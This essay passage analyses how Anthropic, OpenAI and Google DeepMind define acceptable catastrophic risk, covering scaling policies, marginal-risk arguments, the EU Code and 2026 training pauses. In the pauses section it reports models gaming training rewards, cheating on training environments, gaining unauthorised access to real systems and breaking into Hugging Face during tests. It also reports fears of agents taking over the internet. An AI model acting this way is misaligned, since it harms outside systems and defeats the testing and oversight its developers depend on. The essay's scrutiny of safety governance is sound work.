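A company with a fixed limit on risk would keep a dangerous model restricted even after rivals released similar ones. To put that limit in writing, the company would have to state a level of risk, such as a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and the period the 1% covers. It would also have to promise to stop developing or selling its models if it could not stay below that level. The aviation limit mentioned earlier comes close to meeting these requirements.

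Frontier developers have published policies on catastrophic risk since September 2023, when Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted what Anthropic describes as broadly similar frameworks. None of the three companies states a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

The policies do contain numbers, but none that set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, requires the company to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. It describes catastrophic risk only in words, with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples.

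Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its risk reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But in the August report, Anthropic gives no percentages for its main claims about misaligned models. It considers the expected harm from known misalignment low and severe undetected misalignment very unlikely. One reader might take "low" to mean 0.1% and another 3%, so outsiders can't tell whether the company accepts the same risk from one report to the next.

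Anthropic's risk reports cover all of its public models together and appear every three to six months. A company that assesses its models' combined risk can't hide a growing total by splitting it across many small releases. But Anthropic doesn't specify a period over which the total has to stay acceptable.

### Anthropic's promise, 2023 to 2025

In its early policies, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). The promise concerned absolute risk, the total risk from the company's own models. If its safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic had to stop training the model and could not release it.

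Anthropic's policy used capability thresholds instead of a numerical limit on risk. A model that reached a certain dangerous capability needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic described the levels for the models of the time in detail but left those for much stronger models largely undefined.

Under a policy of this kind, a company that finishes the safeguards sooner can release the model sooner. Anthropic intended this, hoping that staff would make faster progress on safeguards if they couldn't launch a model without them, and it credits the policy with its increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biology and chemistry. The policy can therefore reduce risk even if the company later uses every safety gain to build a more capable model, because without the policy it might have released the earlier model with no filter.

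Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. These are the changes that matter most for acceptable risk:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model is far enough below a threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its current security standard must stop |
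| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates the company's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

Some of these changes replaced a rule with a judgement. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough that a model would stay below a threshold even if the company scaled up its training sixfold. By October 2024, Anthropic had found that nobody could predict the effect of further training precisely enough to design such a buffer, so it required informal estimates instead. It also extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left staff too little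 time to improve the tests.

Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month it first applied the security standard to a model. The company argued that terrorists were more likely to get help by tricking a public model than by stealing one, and that the few employees capable of theft hardly affected the risk. That may well be right, but a company can meet a requirement by narrowing it as well as by improving its safeguards, and an outsider who sees only that the company complied can't tell which it did.

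### Absolute and marginal risk

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped the promise to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever other companies do. It now lists the precautions it plans to take on its own alongside more ambitious ones for the whole industry, and writes of the industry-wide ones that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists differ most at the threshold for automated research, where AI replaces the company's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep records of all critical development work and have AI search those records for threats. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk at this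 level but doesn't guarantee its models will be safe.

The company must still assess the absolute risk from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. If the risk across the industry is high, the company may also argue from marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If it does, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The trust is a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors.

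Suppose three companies each have a model that could help terrorists make a weapon, and there is a 10% chance of an attack if at least one of the models is available. Each model alone would carry an absolute risk of 10%. But if the other two are already available, the third adds no risk, so its marginal risk is zero. Each company can truthfully make this argument about its own model, although the danger would disappear if all three withdrew their models.

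An absolute limit of 5% would make all three companies hold back. But if only one company adopted the limit, it would lose its customers and the public would be no safer.

Marginal risk is rarely zero. A second model may be easier to use or reach more people, and for misalignment, it is another system that could go wrong. If two companies' systems each carry an independent 10% risk of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%, up from 10% with only one system. The argument from marginal risk is therefore much stronger for misuse, where one model can substitute for another.

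### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason was this collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

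Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements. According to a RAND report it cites, protecting models from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community. Governments had also done less than the company hoped in 2023, when it expected clear evidence of danger to lead to regulation.

Anthropic found that a model might approach a threshold and no one could tell whether it had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer trials took so much time that stronger models were available before the results came in.

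Ambiguous tests are a particular problem for a policy with a hard stop. If crossing a threshold means halting development, a company's leaders have a strong incentive to conclude that a model falls just short of it, or that the safeguards are good enough. Without the hard stop, they can admit that a model is dangerous and explain what they are doing about it. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have given in to a related temptation by keeping its old structure and defining the remaining levels so that compliance was easy.

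Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, but did not consider its newest model to have reached the threshold yet.

The decision had been close for months. In August, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was below the factor of two that defines the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If the company had been required to stop at the threshold, its right to continue would have depended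 on a 1.5% difference in an uncertain estimate.

The filing shows that Anthropic will declare a threshold crossed when doing so doesn't force it to stop, but not that it would have denied the crossing under the old rules. In May 2025, those rules led Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. But the company describes the cost of those safeguards as reasonable, so it never had to decide whether to make an expensive stop under the old policy.

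Any threshold that requires a company to stop at a certain speed could also take effect too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filings that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only after it had occurred.

### The case against the change

A promise to stop is most useful when a developer has a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic removed its promise before reaching the capability levels where keeping it might have meant giving up a great deal, which suggests that its limit was never fixed. Anthropic can also change the current policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

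Reasoning from marginal risk also gives every developer the same excuse, which Zvi Mowshowitz sums up in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as "you should see the other guy". If each company points to the others, absolute risk can keep rising while each one's marginal risk stays small. To address this problem, Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when absolute risk is high, even if its own contribution is limited. That disclosure could help bring about regulation, but it doesn't reduce the danger by itself.

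GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, values the new risk reports and published safety goals because they make Anthropic's thinking more visible, though outsiders still depend largely on what the company reports about itself. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It concludes that the effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react.

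GovAI's preference is based on the assumption that Anthropic would have broken the old promise. If so, the public has lost little and gained information. If Anthropic would have kept the promise and paused, the public has lost a real limit. Whether that limit would have made anyone safer depends on what Anthropic's rivals would have done during the pause.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

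An appendix to the policy still requires delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, the policy's term for models that cross the threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as long as necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
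- **Its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does.

The promise about a lead resembles the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which the leading team uses its advantage to take precautions. The duty under this promise ends when rivals catch up, even if the company's AI model is as dangerous as before. The promise about careful competitors is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which each company holds back because the others do.

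Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2025, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if it could not rule out danger. Under the appendix, it has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Companies keep much of their research secret, so Anthropic will often lack such evidence and be free to continue. The company also says, as a statement of intent, that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

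Third, if a competitor adopts a much better individual safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This works against risk compensation, since a safety advance at one company would raise the standard at another.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's earlier rule looked more like a ceiling on risk. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025, it replaced this rule with the High and Critical thresholds described earlier.

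The duty to stop is strongest at the Critical level. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same year, pointed out that the company had not yet specified them. When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold in 2026, OpenAI had to judge for itself which safeguards were good enough.

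The framework also has an exception for marginal risk. Another developer might release a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in the same area, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change won't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm.
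- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a severe attack, and OpenAI's model would raise the total to 10.1% with its usual safeguards or 11% with weaker ones. The weaker safeguards would still be far better than the rival's, so the decision to use them depends on whether the extra 0.9 percentage points is a meaningful increase. OpenAI gives no figure for what counts as meaningful.

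OpenAI's exception lets its standards fall as the world gets more dangerous. A company with a fixed target for the total risk to the public would instead have to tighten its safeguards or hold back its model if a rival had already used up most of the acceptable risk. The exception's conditions limit how far OpenAI's standards can fall, and they are stricter than Anthropic's rules in one respect, because OpenAI promises to always remain safer than the careless rival.

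OpenAI may change this wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. By then, new monitoring had added about 20% in computing overhead. In September, OpenAI still assessed Astra under the April 2025 framework.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

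Google DeepMind's thresholds, called "critical capability levels", mark the point at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a "safety case", a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Managers review the safety case before a public release.

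Google DeepMind's policy, like OpenAI's, makes release conditional on a judgement and attaches no probability to it. An earlier version, from February 2025, warned that the precautions would work only if other developers took similar ones, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether others did.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to set their risk limits in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

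A company has to define acceptance criteria for each of these risks. The criteria are normally measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must explain why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds that the model meets the criteria. If the model fails, the company has to add safeguards and assess the risk again, or if necessary restrict or withdraw the model.

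The criteria must include a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose a company's tests have missed up to 20% of a model's true ability, and a dangerous tier starts at a score of 100. The company would treat any model that scores 80 or more as having reached the tier. If better tests missed at most 5%, the cut-off would rise to 95, with the same effect as under the safety-margin rule discussed earlier.

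The Code comes closest of these texts to setting a fixed target because it combines criteria set in advance, a margin and a duty not to proceed. But each company chooses its own criteria, and the Code doesn't set an acceptable probability of disaster.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

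Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. It can therefore make its voluntary policy more flexible without changing its legal obligations in the EU.

### A target, a comparison or a weighing of benefits

| Policy | Standard for acceptable risk | Duty to stop | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023–25 | "Acceptable levels" | Yes, without adequate safeguards | Minor |
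| Anthropic, 2026 | Benefits must justify the risk | Only with a clear lead or careful competitors | Can justify continuing at a high absolute risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk | No release at High, and no further development at Critical, without safeguards | Can lower the required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | An adequate safety case | No release without one | Can affect whether the company follows its own framework |

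Anthropic's early policy came closest to a fixed target. Under its current policy, the company mainly weighs benefits case by case and makes a few promises that depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still set standards that a model must meet, but they decide case by case what meets those standards and can relax them if competitors are careless.

After a safety gain, a company whose policy requires certain safeguards can release a model early without taking more risk than before, and the public can end up safer if a safeguard exceeds the requirement. A company that weighs benefits against risks behaves more like the developer in Trammell's model, which could respond to the gain by accepting more risk.

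The people who approve Anthropic's risk reports could still each apply a private limit, such as 5%, every time, and the written policy would look the same. Of these people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final judgement under that policy.

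## What company leaders have said and done about catastrophic risk

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies a private limit on how much risk to accept, but they can observe how a company behaves when safety improves, a rival moves ahead or the rewards grow.

### Four hypotheses

Suppose a company is about to release a model with a 5% risk of catastrophe, while its most careless rival's model carries a 10% risk. The company could have settled on 5% for at least four reasons:

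- It has a fixed target of 5%.
- It has a target relative to its rivals, such as half the risk that the most careless one takes.
- It has a target that rises with the prize. By the break-even formula, it accepts 5% if a safe release is worth about 1.05 times as much as holding back.
- It has no working target. It builds the strongest model it can by a set date, and the risk happens to be 5%.

The table shows the risk the company would then take after three different changes, if it uses its whole allowance.

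| Hypothesis | A technique halves the risk of every company's models | The rival moves ahead with a model that carries a 20% risk | The extra value of success doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Relative to rivals | 2.5% if the rival keeps its extra safety, 5% if it doesn't | 10% | 5% |
| Rises with the prize | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| No working target | 2.5% | 5% | 5%, or more if the money buys a stronger model |

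A company's response to a safety advance can't show whether its risk target is fixed or rises with the prize, because the company offsets the whole safety gain in both cases. Its response to a rival's advance is more informative. But a company might also respond to a rival because falling behind would leave it with less to lose, which is a version of the hypothesis that the target rises with the prize.

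### What leaders have said about the odds

The heads of the four leading AI companies have all said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe, but only two have given a numerical probability.

| Leader | Occasion | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Podcast interview, October 2023 | 10 to 25% that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Axios conference, September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
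| Elon Musk, xAI | Abundance Summit, March 2024 | About 10 or 20% that AI ends humanity |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | StrictlyVC interview, January 2023 | No number, but the worst case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Podcast interview, July 2025 | No number, but "definitely non-zero" |

None of these figures is the risk that a company accepts from its own models. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if every company continues, and 24% if one quits and its rivals hire its researchers and serve its customers. The head of that company could truthfully put the chance of catastrophe at 25% while accepting only one percentage point of risk from the company's own work. If the remaining companies were less careful, quitting might raise the risk. Amodei similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can leave the world safer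 than if it didn't exist, by publishing its safety techniques and pushing others to match its standards.

A leader who gives such an estimate and carries on must believe that quitting would do little good, or that the benefits justify the added danger. Musk gave the second reason when he said that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one.

Amodei's estimate hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, although both models and safeguards improved a great deal. A forecast of the whole future already includes the progress the forecaster expects, so it should change only when progress is surprising. The stable estimate therefore doesn't necessarily indicate risk compensation.

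In his November 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI has "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". This is compatible with his earlier estimate of 25%. For example, if good choices would reduce the risk to 2% and bad ones would leave it at 50%, an overall risk of 25% implies about a 48% chance of bad choices.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that they can, and argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

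Companies also warn about catastrophe when they raise money. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence of how much risk Anthropic will take.

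### Training that companies delayed

In addition to releasing Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra in stages, Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted training in 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) and Lotz.

| When | Company | Interruption | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview | The model was learning to game its rewards |
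| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Staff were creating environments faster than they could check them |
| August | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests |
| August | OpenAI | Stopped some advanced training for two weeks | Models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test |
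| Announced in November | Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks | To secure the model's files and improve its alignment |

During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, which are sets of practice tasks that reward a model for success. The problems included tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

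These interruptions are evidence against the hypothesis that there is no working target, since a company that cared only about its launch dates would have had less reason to accept them. But some of the work also had commercial value, because a model that cheats on its training tasks may do worse at real ones, and stolen files could help a competitor.

The April freeze is better evidence of restraint than the August pauses, because the company acted before the incidents became public. Nolan writes that by September the two companies seemed to be competing to look careful about safety without slowing down so much that customers left. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the pauses were a good first step, but that the world needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

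OpenAI may also have cancelled a release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing The New York Times, reported in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) that the company had said it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Cancelling a model is stronger evidence than delaying one that a company limits the risk it will accept, although it can reuse much of the work in a successor.

When OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August, Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed its planned safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused part of its training.

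Staff pressure could explain some of this caution. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause. A company that slows down to keep its researchers may not have decided how much risk is acceptable.

#### How much time a delay costs

A company can lose much less progress than the length of an interruption suggests. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Using a model, Lifland estimates that it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research, which can improve the later run.

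Postponing training by six weeks would be strong evidence of restraint if the next model's abilities arrived six weeks later as a result, but much weaker evidence if they arrived only three days later.

### Warnings that did not slow a release

In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. They warned that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the excerpt in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

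OpenAI responded that it takes safety concerns seriously and had slowed some of its AI development, as 杨 reported in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). But Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some employees had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had also shortened its testing periods, from about six months for GPT-4 to less than a week for some testers of its later o3 model. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. If so, the company used better testing methods to move faster, without necessarily accepting more risk. But if the shorter tests missed more problems, it accepted more risk to keep its schedule.

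If a company kept its release date whatever the tests found, that would fit the hypothesis that it has no working risk target. The emails don't prove that OpenAI did this, since its executives may have thought the danger was acceptable. However, part of the employees' complaint was that poor monitoring made it hard to judge what the models could do, and a company can't hold its risk at 5% if it doesn't know whether the risk is 2% or 20%.

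In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of capability, but that the same standard of work would be inadequate for stronger models. A company with a fixed risk target would reason this way, because it needs better safeguards to keep risk constant as capability rises.

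After models gained unauthorised access to real systems in the summer, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct alarms about flawed training environments. Anthropic may therefore have let its risk rise while intending to keep it constant.

### From testing rules to a call for slower progress

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and wanted governments to block models that failed high safety standards. He did not yet ask companies to slow down. He thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI began to threaten humanity as a whole, but warned against acting before the evidence justified it.

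The employees' open letter followed in July. Nolan reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and that both companies endorsed it within hours. The letter asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if that became necessary, so supporting it does not necessarily mean thinking that development should slow now.

By September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought AI development should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained that two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee quit over safety, according to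 Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

We would expect a leader with a fixed risk target to call for a slowdown when safety lags. If capability advances faster than safety, the risk rises above the target, and the company has to hold capability back until safety catches up.

But a leader with no risk target could reach the same conclusion by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of delay. Amodei partly argues this way. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Current models give them much more to study, so he expects an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this reasoning, the best time to slow down is when researchers can use the time well, even if the risk was just as high before.

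Musk, Altman and Hassabis all supported the essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right", and Altman's agreement that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the replies committed a company to a particular speed. Berkowitz points out that the leaders had a political motive, since midterm elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were discussing much harsher restrictions.

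#### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the commitments as voluntary, and Gan notes that the accord has no penalties.

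Amodei called the accord "a start". If companies hold back only when their rivals do, an agreement among all of them could change how much risk each one accepts. The accord is a poor test of that idea because a company can comply with it and still develop at full speed.

On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may have protected its decisions from public shareholders' demands, but OpenAI was still trying to raise the money it needed to keep building. Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

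#### Anthropic's waiting period

In November, Amodei proposed a law that would stop a company from using a much stronger model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building better versions of themselves faster than people can check them. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait of its own for each model that advances the frontier.

Lifland estimated how much these waits would slow progress if companies kept to them throughout the takeoff period:

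| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The 14-day wait would still achieve far more than the six-week training delay, because it would apply to each new model.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own, but wants at least 60 days if the law binds everyone. This is some of the clearest evidence that its risk target depends on what rivals do. Two other considerations may partly explain the difference. Anthropic's own wait is an experiment that it could extend, and a common rule would do more for safety than one company's restraint. But a company with a fixed target would wait as long as its own models required, whatever its rivals did.

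### Slowing down only as far as rivals allow

Amodei says democratic countries should slow AI development by no more than their companies' lead over those in authoritarian states, mainly China. If they slow down more than that, he expects Chinese projects to overtake them and create a serious national security risk.

Suppose a new system carries a 20% risk today, and each six months of delay halves it. Reaching 5% would take a year. Companies that follow Amodei's rule would delay only until their lead runs out, then proceed at whatever risk remains. That would be 7% with a nine-month lead and 14% with a three-month lead.

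The leaders may still care about safety. If a Chinese system would carry a 30% risk and launching first would prevent its release, proceeding at 14% could be the safest choice. But a rule that permits 5% in one case and 14% in another is not a fixed target. A company following such a rule is closer to Redwood Research's "rushed reasonable developer", which takes risks itself to avoid what it considers a worse danger from others.

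Amodei also argues that coordination between American companies would give them time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. He says that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This last promise implies some upper limit on risk, though he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

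#### Two opposite objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, responded to the September essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they refused, people would know they were playing election politics or seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

Sacks's challenge is a good test of whether a company will accept less risk alone but a poor test of its sincerity, because a company with a target relative to its rivals could honestly want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Amodei had already answered the charge of regulatory capture in August, when he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. The measures he announced in November partly meet Sacks's challenge, since Anthropic adopted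 them without a law, but Lifland's estimates suggest that they delay the company by only a few weeks.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, objects that Anthropic is doing too little. He considers even the standards it wants others to copy "still woefully inadequate", and argues that by racing towards superintelligence it leads its rivals to race as well. He also points out that a company doesn't have to be first to set an example.

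Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to raise standards at other companies, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The extra speed may be worth it if Anthropic's example makes rivals much safer, but if they copy its pace more than its precautions, Anthropic raises the total risk even when its own models are the safest available.

### Has a larger prize made companies bolder?

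According to Quartz, Amodei argued in an earlier essay that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down, even if the risks are enormous.

In 2026, investors were preparing to value both companies at more than $1 trillion, yet the companies paused training and called for slower progress. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the prize hypothesis well. If only the size of the prize mattered, the companies should have become bolder.

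However, the danger grew at the same time. A company that raised the risk it accepted from 5% to 10% might still have slowed down because its next model would have carried a 20% risk without further safety work. A company also has more to lose in a catastrophe as it becomes more valuable, which would make it more cautious. Public pauses therefore can't show whether the risk companies accepted rose or fell.

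### Data that would separate the hypotheses

To test whether companies work to a fixed risk target, researchers would need the companies' own risk estimates from before each decision, including decisions to cancel or postpone a model, and the planned release dates from before and after each safety advance. A fixed target should make the final estimates cluster just below the same number. If there is no working target, safety advances should not change the release dates, and the estimates should vary.

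Researchers could test whether a company's risk tolerance is fixed by comparing the risk it was willing to accept in the weeks before a rival's unexpected release with the risk it accepted afterwards. They would have to exclude cases in which the rival also revealed a new safety technique, since the technique could itself change the company's plans.

Researchers could test the prize hypothesis by looking for events that raise a company's rewards without changing its technology, such as a large new contract. Anthropic's stock market debut in November may not be a useful test, because the company announced its new safety measures less than two weeks later and could have planned them long before.

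All of these tests would be difficult because there are few releases to compare. Suppose a company's risk estimates typically vary by 2 percentage points from one release to the next. Researchers would need about 16 releases before the change and 16 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted risk from 5% to 7%. Few companies release that many major models before their methods and leadership change.

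Researchers could learn more from a company's individual decisions if they knew what it would have done without a given safety test or safeguard. Before the test or safeguard is ready, executives could record whether they would release the model without it, and what result would make them wait. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. These evaluators could keep the records confidential until they were no longer useful to rivals.
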